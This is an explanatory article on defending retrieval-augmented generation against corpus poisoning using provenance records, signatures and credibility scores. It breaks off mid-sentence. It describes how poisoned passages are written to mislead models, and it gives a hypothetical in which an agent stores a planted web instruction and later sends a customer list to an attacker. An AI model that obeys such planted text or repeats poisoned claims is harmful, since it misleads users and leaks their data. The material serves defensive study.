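# Source provenance and credibility signals for ranking and screening retrieved documents in LLM systems

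## What provenance, credibility and poisoning mean for a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents on the subject of a question and gives them to a language model as evidence for its answer. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date and doesn't include a company's private files. RAG supplies the missing material when the user asks a question. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use it, as do many customer-support and internal company assistants.

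The method also makes the model depend on whoever wrote the documents. Anyone who can add a false page to the collection can change the system's answers without altering the model. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, and the planted page a poisoned document. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists some ways such documents can enter the collection: Wikipedia edits, web pages built to rank well in search engines, user uploads, company wikis and third-party imports.

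One defence against false pages is to use information about their sources. If a system has information that one page came from a health ministry and another from an anonymous blog, it can rank the ministry's page higher or keep the blog from reaching the model. How much this helps depends on what source information the system has and what kind of false page it retrieves.

### From a question to an answer

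Suppose a patient asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a drug. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Long before the question, the operator has gathered a collection of documents and split them into chunks, often of a few hundred words. An encoder, which is a neural network, has turned each chunk into an embedding: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. When the question arrives, the encoder does the same to the question, and the retriever computes a similarity score for every chunk:

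s(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))

Here q is the question, d a chunk, E the encoder, and sim a measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree, usually the cosine of the angle between them or their dot product. The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks as candidates. Many systems then add a reranking step, in which a slower model reads the question together with each candidate, scores the pair again and keeps only the best few. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as standard in production. Finally, the system assembles a prompt from an instruction, the question and the remaining chunks, and the language model writes the answer.

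For the dose question, the retriever finds four documents.

| Document | Dose it gives | Similarity score | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted blog page | 80 mg (false) | 0.90 | 1 |
| News report | 40 mg | 0.65 | 2 |
| Forum post | 40 mg | 0.62 | 3 |
| Government guideline | 40 mg | 0.60 | 4 |

The planted page ranks first and the guideline last, so with room for only three documents in the prompt, the model would never see the guideline. Yet the retriever has worked correctly. It scores documents by how close they are in meaning to the question, and the attacker wrote the blog page to match the question as closely as possible, while the guideline covers much besides the maximum dose. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retriever will return any text that looks close to the question, whether or not it is true. According to *Source-Aware Reranking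 for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), standard pipelines have no defence against this because they rank by similarity alone and ignore where a document came from.

A defence can act at three points on this path.

- On entry, the operator can check a document's origin before it joins the collection, and refuse it. The check runs once per document and adds no delay when a user asks something, but it has to judge the page without knowing which question the page targets.
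- At ranking, the system can adjust the order so that a document from a poor source needs a higher similarity to reach the top. This only demotes. If the prompt has room for all four documents, the blog page still reaches the model.
- Before generation, the system can screen the candidate list and remove documents from it. By now it knows the question and can compare the candidates with one another.

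The dominant published defence is to screen retrieved documents before generation, according to the preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026). Some defences act later. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, includes a traceback stage, in which an operator who has noticed a wrong answer looks for the document that caused it.

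### Provenance, credibility and truth

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, how it arrived and how it was changed along the way. The source label is the part of that record that a ranking or screening rule uses, such as the publisher or the arrival channel. Credibility is how often a source, or a source of that type, is right, and a credibility score expresses this as a number. Truth is a property of a single statement, such as "the maximum dose is 40 mg", and doesn't depend on who makes it.

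People often confuse provenance, credibility and poisoning, and a system that does so will make several kinds of mistakes. The planted blog page, for example, can have perfect provenance and still give the wrong dose. The crawler accurately logged its address and the date, and nobody has altered the text since. That record establishes which page the system holds, but not whether to believe it.

A credible source can also carry a false statement. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) gives the example of PubMed, a widely used medical literature database in which researchers have found fraudulent data and publications. A system that trusts PubMed, with good reason, will pass those papers on. Attackers can also write false statements into a trusted source directly. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites what it calls a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously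 edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Because a source's credibility score averages over everything the source publishes, it can be a poor guide to the particular pages and sentences an attacker chooses to change.

Sources of low standing can also make true statements, as the forum post in the example does when it gives the right dose. Commercial pages are a more common case. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a vendor's product comparison may report accurate specifications and that a review paid for by sales commissions may contain useful measurements. The harm comes when the system presents an interested party's evidence as independent. The paper proposes using the question to decide whether to pass each page, add context to it, exclude it or send it for review, instead of permanently labelling the publisher.

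A text can also be true and have a credible author but lack provenance. For example, someone might paste the guideline's dosing paragraph into a shared folder without noting its origin. The paragraph is correct and the ministry that wrote it is credible, but the system can't connect the two and has to treat the text as anonymous. An attacker, by contrast, wants the system to attribute a false text to the ministry. Making untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source is called laundering.

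A system that records provenance and estimates credibility still has only evidence about whether a document is true. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge this limit by excluding "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from their threat model. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that even a system that cites flawlessly needs trustworthy sources. An operator who admits only vetted documents can trust them but cannot cover every question, while open web search finds something on almost any subject, but the quality is uneven.

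### What attackers plant

Some planted documents contain hidden instructions for the model to give a certain answer, a technique known as prompt injection. It often works, but the instructions make these documents easier to detect, because ordinary reference documents seldom contain instructions for a language model. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a detector built on a language model, which caught 95 percent of such texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean ones.

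Other attackers use meaningless strings of characters, optimised using the retriever's parameters so that each string's embedding is close to the question's. In a comparison by Zou and colleagues, the retriever returned nearly all such strings for questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. But the system gave the attacker's answer only 1 percent of the time, because the strings contain no claim for the model to repeat.

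Plausible poison is harder to deal with because it is fluent, on topic and free of instructions, but false. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, later presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, made it the standard threat. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the poisoned document and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages supporting a false answer, then repeated the question at the start of each passage to make the two more similar. Without this repetition, the attack's success rate fell from 97 to 69 percent on Natural Questions but barely changed on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The repetition later made many published defences look more effective than they were.

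The main result came from planting five passages for each of 100 target questions per dataset, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA and 91 percent from MS MARCO, a set drawn from Bing searches. Without an attack, it answered 70, 80 and 83 percent of the target questions correctly, respectively.

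These figures depend on the set-up. The retriever passed five texts to the model and selected nearly all of the attacker's five planted texts, so the model read almost nothing else, and it is not very surprising that it repeated the claim. Mohanty and colleagues ran the original passages against the full Natural Questions collection with a different retriever and different models, and measured 79 percent. Nie and colleagues found that many poisoning attacks weaken considerably once a system splits documents and reranks the pieces. At their smallest chunk size, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of 32 percent of the whole document's similarity to the question, but a chunk needed about 70 percent to survive reranking reliably. Splitting probably protects against longer planted pages more than short ones. Kumar and Sahaym put the median PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions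 at 36 words, which many systems would store in one piece. Nie and colleagues also built an attack that accounts for splitting and reranking, and its best chunks kept a median of 81 percent.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack, CorruptRAG, that plants only one text per question. They argued that planting five takes a lot of work and is easy to notice, and that it is also unrealistic because most questions in a sample of 50 had fewer than three truly relevant texts among the top five. CorruptRAG's text dismisses the correct answer as outdated and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. In the dose example, the blog page would say that the old 40 mg limit has since risen to 80 mg. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, the attack succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions, compared with 52 to 83 percent for PoisonedRAG limited to one text. When Zhang and colleagues gave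 the model additional correct texts, success on Natural Questions fell from 69 to 14 percent for the single PoisonedRAG text but only from 97 to 80 percent for one version of CorruptRAG.

The detector that had caught 95 percent of the hidden instructions caught 10 percent of the CorruptRAG texts and flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. It failed because medical guidelines do change, and an honest notice of a revised dose also calls the old figure outdated. A reader cannot tell which notice is genuine from the wording alone, but might be able to by knowing who published it. This is the best argument for taking sources into account.

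Attackers can also imitate the signs of a good source. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), also needs only one document. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe it as supporting the false answer with invented citations of experts and institutions. They compared four published single-document attacks with one of their own on eight language models from four vendors, and the most effective attack depended strongly on the model. Most of the percentages above come from models that their makers have long since replaced. They show that plausible poisoned documents can work, but not how often they would work on a current system.

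### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that studies claiming "protection" often measure different things. For poisoning, six measures cover most of what a reader needs to know.

| Measure | Definition | In the dose example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer | The assistant answers 80 mg |
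| Miss rate | Share of poisoned documents that a screen lets through | The blog page reaches the prompt |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean documents that a screen removes | The screen removes the guideline |
| AUROC | Probability that a screen scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one | The blog page looks more suspicious than the news report |
| Accuracy on clean questions | Share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has attacked it | The assistant answers 40 mg from the three honest documents |
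| Refusal rate | Share of questions the system declines to answer | The assistant gives no dose |

Attack success rate is measured on answers and miss rate on documents, so one can be high while the other is low. If an attacker plants five pages and a screen catches four, the miss rate is only 20 percent, but CorruptRAG shows that the one remaining page may be enough. Conversely, a poisoned document that reaches the model sometimes doesn't change its answer. Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's reply. Zou and colleagues checked this string matching by hand and found similar totals. With GPT-4, for example, the success rate was 92 percent by human judgement and 97 percent by string matching. However, string matching wrongly counts a reply as a successful attack if it mentions the 80 mg figure in order to reject it.

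Even a low false-positive rate soon removes many good documents. A screen with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, applied to ten clean candidates per question, removes an average of one good document every two questions. For the dose question, the removed document might be the guideline.

AUROC runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. A running system also needs a deployed threshold, the score at which it removes a document, and AUROC doesn't depend on where that threshold is set. If a screen gives every poisoned page a suspicion score of 0.3 and every clean page 0.1, its AUROC is 1. But with the threshold set at 0.5, the screen removes nothing and its miss rate is 100 percent.

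A system that declines every question has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a low success rate means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions. Refusal can also be the attacker's goal. In a jamming attack, the attacker plants a document to stop the system from answering, so a patient who needs to know a dose can't get it.

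## Recording where each document came from

A system can rank or screen documents by source only if it recorded the source when each document arrived. The page may later change or disappear, and a chunk of text seldom shows who published it. Seven fields cover most of what later steps need. An attacker can fill in some of them, so the system must also record who supplied each value.

| Field | What it records | Who can supply a reliable value |
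|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | The person or organisation responsible for the text | The publisher, by signing; otherwise the receiving system, from the address |
| Address | Where the system fetched the text | The receiving system |
| Arrival channel | How the text came in: crawler, staff upload, customer upload, partner feed, output of a tool | The receiving system |
| Retrieval time | When the text arrived | The receiving system |
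| Version | Which edition of the text this is | The publisher, by signing; otherwise the receiving system, by numbering the copies it has fetched |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint of the exact text | The receiving system; a publisher can also sign one |
| Chain of edits | What changed, and who changed it | The publisher for changes before arrival, the receiving system for changes after it |

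Documents also contain claims about their own origin and reliability. The planted blog page from the dose example might have a pharmacist's byline, a recent review date and a line claiming the health ministry's approval. The person who invented the dose could have invented all of these too. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, note that anyone can easily edit unsigned metadata. A system can keep such claims for later investigation, but they shouldn't improve a document's rank. The system can reasonably accept an admission against the author's interest, such as a "sponsored content" notice.

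Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested whether text could gain the trust of AI agents by declaring itself trustworthy. These agents are language models that can take actions such as making payments. The attacker's text included phrases such as "Bank-confirmed". The attack succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs with no defence, and in 12.9 percent when a language model checked the text for malicious content. It never succeeded when the system ignored the text's claims about itself and based trust on how the text had arrived.

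### Hashes, signatures and channel labels

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. When a document arrives, the system computes its hash and adds it to a hash manifest, a list of the documents in the collection with their hashes. Later, the system recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has changed 40 mg to 80 mg in a stored guideline, the two hashes won't match.

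A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the system made the manifest entry. An insider who can edit both the documents and the manifest could change a document and its hash together, so the operator has to either sign the manifest or store it where people who can edit the documents can't change it.

With a digital signature, a publisher can vouch for a text before it reaches the system. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes that each government document carry an attestation of this form:

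A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩, where σ = Sign(private key, h ‖ s ‖ t)

Here h is the hash of document d, s the name of the source, τ its trust level, k a fingerprint of the signing key, t the time and σ the signature. The sign ‖ means joining values together. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid σ for a new text, and copying one from a genuine document doesn't work because the hash won't match. But the signature doesn't cover τ, so the receiving system should look up the trust level itself rather than accept the one sent with the document.

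The system can assign channel labels without help from publishers. The crawler marks everything it fetches as coming from the open web, including a page that lists the ministry as its publisher, and the upload form marks everything it receives as an upload. For this to work, the system has to authenticate each channel, for example by requiring a partner's feed to log in with a key. Channel labels are too coarse to distinguish the ministry's guideline from the planted blog page, because both come from the open web. The system also needs each page's address to do that.

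### What a C2PA credential proves

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The coalition designed the standard mainly for images, audio and video, and describes adoption as opt-in (C2PA, 2025).

A credential starts with assertions about the file, such as which camera took a picture or which program edited it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software wraps these assertions into a claim, signs the claim with the signer's key and binds everything into a C2PA manifest. The manifest usually contains a hash of the file, so that nobody can attach the manifest to a different file.

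A valid signature shows that the credential hasn't changed since signing and that the holder of a particular key signed it, but the credential's assertions can still be misleading. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with AI and signed them with a manifest that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The manifests were valid because the specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made an image. The researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so the test doesn't show that an established publisher would sign such a manifest.

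A valid signature from the ministry shows a retrieval system only who published the guideline. Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, point out that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

C2PA acknowledges that its design does not prevent someone from removing a manifest completely. A file without a manifest looks the same whether the publisher never signed it, a website dropped the manifest during upload or an attacker stripped it. As long as most honest documents are unsigned, a missing manifest is weak evidence of anything, but it is a good reason to reject a document if the supposed publisher is known to sign everything. An attacker can also replace a manifest with a new one that is valid but carries a different signer's key, so a screening rule has to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

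*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough security analysis of C2PA so far, examines its specifications, several tools for checking credentials and the programme that certifies products. It concludes that C2PA doesn't achieve even the security goals it claims.

- The specification makes it optional to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
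- Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection.
- Signers can leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with the location of a photo, and when the researchers changed the location, a checking tool displayed the false one.
- Credentials expire. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was the same.

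Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the suggestions made by Golaszewski and colleagues. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses yet. An operator who wants to use credentials anyway should check the signature and revocation status when a document arrives and store the result with the date, since a later check may fail only because the certificate has expired.

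### Signed text and web pages

Most documents in a retrieval collection are text, for which signing is much less mature. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that C2PA credentials worked for text only inside file formats that support metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. The specification now goes further. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library on PyPI, covers three methods in version 2.4. One places the manifest in tags on a web page. Another puts it in a comment or header block, which suits source code and configuration files. The third encodes it as invisible characters within plain text. Publishers can also keep a manifest in a separate repository, which C2PA recommends for formats that can't hold one.

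The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, so they could identify the source of the dosing paragraph that someone pastes into a shared folder without naming the ministry. But according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another library, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. According to a 2026 document from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, C2PA's use of the characters also breaks that standard's rules. Attackers hide text in invisible characters too, so a careful system removes them when a document arrives, and would have to check the credential before doing so. If the system then splits the text, a signature over a whole guideline can't verify a 300-word chunk by itself.

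No one seems to have published figures on how many web pages or text files carry signatures. Patil writes that the necessary infrastructure doesn't yet exist for most government documents, although the US Government Publishing Office signs those in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For now, an operator should probably expect nearly all web pages to be unsigned and rely mainly on the address, channel and hash that its own system records.

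### How provenance is lost inside the system

Even a good record can become separated from its text once the document is in the system, sometimes as early as chunking. The security firm 8kSec warns that splitting text purely by character count can put trusted text and an attacker's text in the same chunk. If a page contains the ministry's guideline followed by readers' comments, for example, a chunk might start with the official dose and end with a stranger's false correction, all under the ministry's name. The remedy is to split at the boundaries between sources and give each chunk the record of the text it came from. When the system combines chunks, Patil's rule gives the result the label of its least trusted part.

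Summaries are harder to handle. Louck studied them in AI agents with long-term memory, which save notes in one session and use them in later ones. In one example, an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. By then the note looks like something the agent wrote, and nothing connects it to the web page.

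This is laundering, and Louck identifies three channels for it.

- In self-summarisation, the agent rewrites untrusted text as its own note.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns text that the attacker controls.
- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several untrusted items that agree with one another.

An ordinary retrieval system can have the same problems if it saves summaries of web pages and labels them as internal documents, or if it uses a company search tool that returns text from a customer's upload. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues manufactured corroboration by planting five matching passages for each question.

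Louck uses the term malleable for a defence that laundering can fool. Let D(x) be the level of authority that a defence gives to item x, with untrusted lowest, the agent's own notes in the middle and trusted highest. The defence is malleable if there is some item x and some series τ of the three laundering steps for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A defence is malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority without approval from a trusted source or the user. It is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every item x and every series of steps τ, where D is the authority the defence assigns. Judging an item by its wording is malleable because a summary changes the wording. Lineage tracking, which follows links from each item back to the items it came from, is malleable when a summary or tool breaks a link.

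Three theorems follow, all about whether an untrusted item can cause a consequential action, such as a payment, without proper approval.

1. If a defence decides from an item's content, or from links that depend on the content, an attacker can launder an item past it.
2. If the system doesn't record the origin when it stores an item, an attacker can also succeed, so recording it at that moment is necessary.
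3. It is sufficient to tie authority to the recorded origin and to raise it only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, or when the user approves that specific action.

Louck established these results with a program that checks every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The third theorem held in all 3,270 states the model could reach. A further check found that no single step could break the safety condition. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of slots and sessions, but no complete machine-checked proof covers the unlimited case. The third theorem is not very surprising, because the proposed rule permits an action only when the safety condition is met. The first theorem is more useful to a designer because it rules out a whole class of defences, however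 well they are tuned.

The benchmark compared the proposed rule with four alternatives on eight models from six vendors. The figures below are percentages.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring content for trustworthiness | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Lineage tracking | 0 | 47 | 100 |
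| Controls that assume stored memory is clean | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Louck's origin rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack, but laundered attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. The competing defences were Louck's own versions of each type, so the original products might do somewhat better. Louck also tried a stricter form of lineage tracking, which refuses any item whose origin is unclear. In a smaller test it cut success through self-summarisation from 78 percent to zero, but 74 percent of tool echoes still got through, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. The origin rule also makes more work for the user, who has to confirm any action that rests on untrusted information without two trusted sources to support it.

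These guarantees hold only if the system labels each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system will still label its output as trusted. In a test on three models, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67 percent succeeded with two independent ones. When the same organisation ran both compromised sources, 67 percent of attacks succeeded if the system counted the sources separately, and none did if it counted them as one.

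The guarantees also cover only consequential actions. Untrusted memory can still influence what the system tells the user, and Louck reports that this bias remained high under every defence tested, including the proposed one. The zero in the table therefore doesn't apply to the answer a patient receives about a maximum dose, though it would apply to ordering the drug if the assistant could do that. Question-answering systems still need to record each document's origin when it arrives and keep it attached through every summary and tool.

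### When a trusted source changes

Even a correct label can mislead if the source behind it has changed. Someone who steals a ministry editor's password can publish a false dose at the genuine address. If the website signs its pages automatically, the false page will also have a valid signature. Or the ministry may let an old domain name lapse, and whoever buys it can publish at an address that the operator still lists as official. An operator can limit the damage by periodically checking who owns the listed addresses and by checking each changed page as if it were a new document. But honest revisions change pages too, so the operator can't distinguish an attack from an update by the new hash alone.

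Insiders can also alter documents. Patil designed RAGShield for government information such as tax rules and benefit amounts, where a small change to a figure can cost people money. In the first version of the paper, Patil tested it on 500 Wikipedia passages, with simulated signatures and 63 attack documents. With no defence, attacks by outsiders without a key succeeded on 8 to 13 percent of questions, and checking signatures stopped all of them. The check had no effect on attacks by insiders with a valid key, which succeeded on 8 percent of questions, or 11 percent when the insiders tailored their documents to the defence.

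Patil then added checks that compared each new document's embedding with those of existing documents, and these caught all of the insiders' additions. But the checks depended on the existing collection being clean. Attacks succeeded on 5.7 percent of questions when 5 percent of the collection was already poisoned, and on 12.9 percent when 10 percent was. The checks also skipped changes to documents already in the collection. When an insider changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents, the attack succeeded on 17.5 percent of questions. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, so rerunning the checks on them would hardly have helped. Patil recommends keeping a hash manifest, which would have revealed every edit, and requiring fresh approval for each change.

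A later version of the paper stopped using embeddings for this purpose, because changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 leaves the topic the same and barely changes the embedding. The new method extracts each figure and what it refers to, compares it with the same figure in other official sources, and checks whether any change came when the agency normally updates it. Patil tested it with 430 altered figures on a collection of 2,742 passages from the US tax authority. No attack succeeded, whereas 82 percent succeeded against embedding-based defences, which Patil had rebuilt from their published descriptions.

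This method would suit drug doses, which many documents report, but it can fail if most of the sources are wrong. An attacker who knows how it works can also write the number in words, express it as a percentage of another figure or shorten it to a form like "$15.5K". In Patil's tests, all three got past the extractor every time. A planted page giving the dose as "eighty milligrams" might also get past it.

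### A record for the dosing guideline

Suppose that in March 2026 the crawler fetches the government guideline from the dose example. A minimal record might look like this (the values, like the example, are invented):

| Field | Value | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Health ministry | The receiving system, from a list of addresses that staff have checked |
| Address | The guideline's page on the ministry's website | The receiving system |
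| Arrival channel | Crawler, approved sites | The receiving system |
| Retrieval time | 3 March 2026, 09:14 UTC | The receiving system |
| Version | Third copy fetched from this address | The receiving system |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the cleaned text, beginning 7c1e | The receiving system |
| Signature | None found | The receiving system |
| Chain of edits | Menus removed; text split into 12 chunks; wording unchanged | The receiving system |
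| Claimed revision | "Revision 5, approved by the medicines committee" | The document itself; ranking ignores it |

The system can derive the source label "government website, approved crawl" from this record. Each of the 12 chunks links to the record and has its own hash. If an employee later pastes the dosing paragraph into a shared folder, the copy gets a separate record, with "staff upload" as its channel and "unknown" as its publisher. Staff can correct the publisher after matching the text to the ministry's page.

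## Scoring the credibility of a source

A label such as "government website, approved crawl" can affect a document's rank only after the system turns it into a numerical score. The simplest method is for the operator to assign a score to each type of source. Organisations that rate news sites publish scores for individual websites. Programs can also compute scores by analysing the links between documents, measuring how often sources agree, or using a trained model. Computed scores can cover many more sources, but attackers can influence more of the data behind them.

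### Scores set by hand

A hand-set score, or prior, expresses how far the operator expects a type of source to be right before looking at any particular document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used these priors for health information:

| Source type | Prior λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
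| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system looks up the prior for a document's source type and multiplies it by the document's similarity score. This requires only a source-type label for each document. The priors are assumptions about health sources, and nobody has checked them against how often each type is right. A document of unknown origin gets 0.35, less than a blog post, so the dosing paragraph that an employee pasted into a shared folder would score below an equally similar blog post, even though the ministry wrote it.

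Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the priors on 120 health documents, in ten of which they had planted false medical claims. They asked ten questions and compared the top five documents with and without the priors. The share of the top five that was relevant to the question, called precision at 5, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the poisoned share fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 documents to 14 across the ten questions. The rise in precision is weak evidence of protection, because any document on the right topic counted as relevant.

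The number of poisoned documents in the top five fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. On those two, the priors may have pushed down unpoisoned documents from low-rated sources and allowed poisoned ones to move up. With so few questions, a difference of two documents could easily be chance. The test also favoured the priors, because every poisoned document was labelled AI-generated or user-generated. Poisoned documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress.

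The exact values of the priors seem to matter less than the gap between the highest and lowest. On four of the questions, precision at 5 was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and 0.80 with a gap of 0.65, as in the table. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further gain.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the priors after each question:

new λ(s) = old λ(s) + 0.05 × δ

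Here δ is +0.3 if the source type was expected to be relevant, −0.5 if the document was poisoned and −0.1 otherwise, and λ stays between 0.10 and 1. After ten questions, the scores of the four highest-rated source types had risen, including government from 0.90 to 0.995, and the others hadn't changed. The feedback came from an answer key, which a running system wouldn't have. If the system learned from users' clicks or ratings instead, an attacker could send false feedback to raise a source's score.

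The most direct way to cheat a hand-set prior is to obtain a better label. Even if the receiving system assigns all the labels itself, every page with the same label gets the same score, including a false page that someone has managed to publish on a government site.

### Ratings of individual websites

Rating lists give each website a score. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the company NewsGuard rates news sites on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and separate news from opinion. It gives each site up to 100 points and treats sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another rating organisation, scores factual reporting on a 10-point scale, where higher scores are worse.

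*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six lists of news site ratings, which varied widely in coverage. As of September 2022, NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the sites in the paper's collection, MBFC 3,216 and Ad Fontes Media 283. One set of ratings by professional fact-checkers covered only 60. NewsGuard and MBFC had 1,691 sites in common.

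Where lists overlapped, they mostly agreed on which sites were better. The correlations between pairs of lists ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, then used principal component analysis to combine all the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites. This method finds the weighted combination that accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include them.

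The table shows some of the ratings on a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The lists agree much better on the order of sites than on their scores, so an operator can't apply one list's cut-off to another. Removing every site that scores below 0.60 would exclude 80 percent of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29 percent of those Ad Fontes Media rated.

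An operator also has to decide how to treat sites that have no rating. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so to compare it with other ratings, Lin and colleagues gave every listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. The site whatdoesitmean.com, which MBFC rated 0.11, was not on the index and so scored 1. A retrieval system that treats unlisted sites as safe would make the same mistake with any website an attacker had just set up. Treating them all as unsafe would exclude most of the web, including many specialist sites that news-rating organisations have no reason to rate.

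Critics, many of them American conservatives, accuse NewsGuard of political bias, which the company denies. Agreement between the lists can't settle the dispute. Lin and colleagues point out that combining several lists dilutes a bias found in only one, but a bias common to all would remain.

Ratings of whole sites are imprecise because low-scoring sites often reprint accurate reports from news agencies such as the Associated Press. A single score is almost meaningless for platforms where anyone can publish, such as YouTube, Blogspot and Medium, and Lin and colleagues left them out of their comparison. An attacker can't easily change a rating that a person assigned after examining a site, but can try to publish on a site that already has a good rating.

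### Authority from links and citations

PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages, scores a page by the links it receives. A link from a page with a high score counts for more, and a page that links to many others divides its influence among them. For document i, the score is

α(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [w(j, i) / W(j)] × α(j)

where n is the number of documents, and the sum runs over every document j that links to i. The strength of that link is w(j, i), and W(j) is the total strength of all the links from j. The constant β is usually 0.85. The first term gives every document a small score even if nothing links to it. Because each score depends on others, a program starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they settle.

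*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applied this to cyber threat intelligence, the reports on hackers and malicious software that security organisations share. A report on a new attack is often the first on its subject, so there is little to check it against, and attackers can easily imitate the style of a genuine report.

Such reports rarely cite each other formally, and a newer report may cite an older one to refute it. AuthRank therefore uses a language model, Gemma 2, to infer the links. For each pair of documents whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5, the model rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer document continues the older one's discussion. That rating becomes the strength of a link from the newer document to the older one. A newer document that contradicts the older one will usually have no link to it.

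PageRank favours old documents, which have had longer to collect links, so AuthRank reduces a document's score as it ages:

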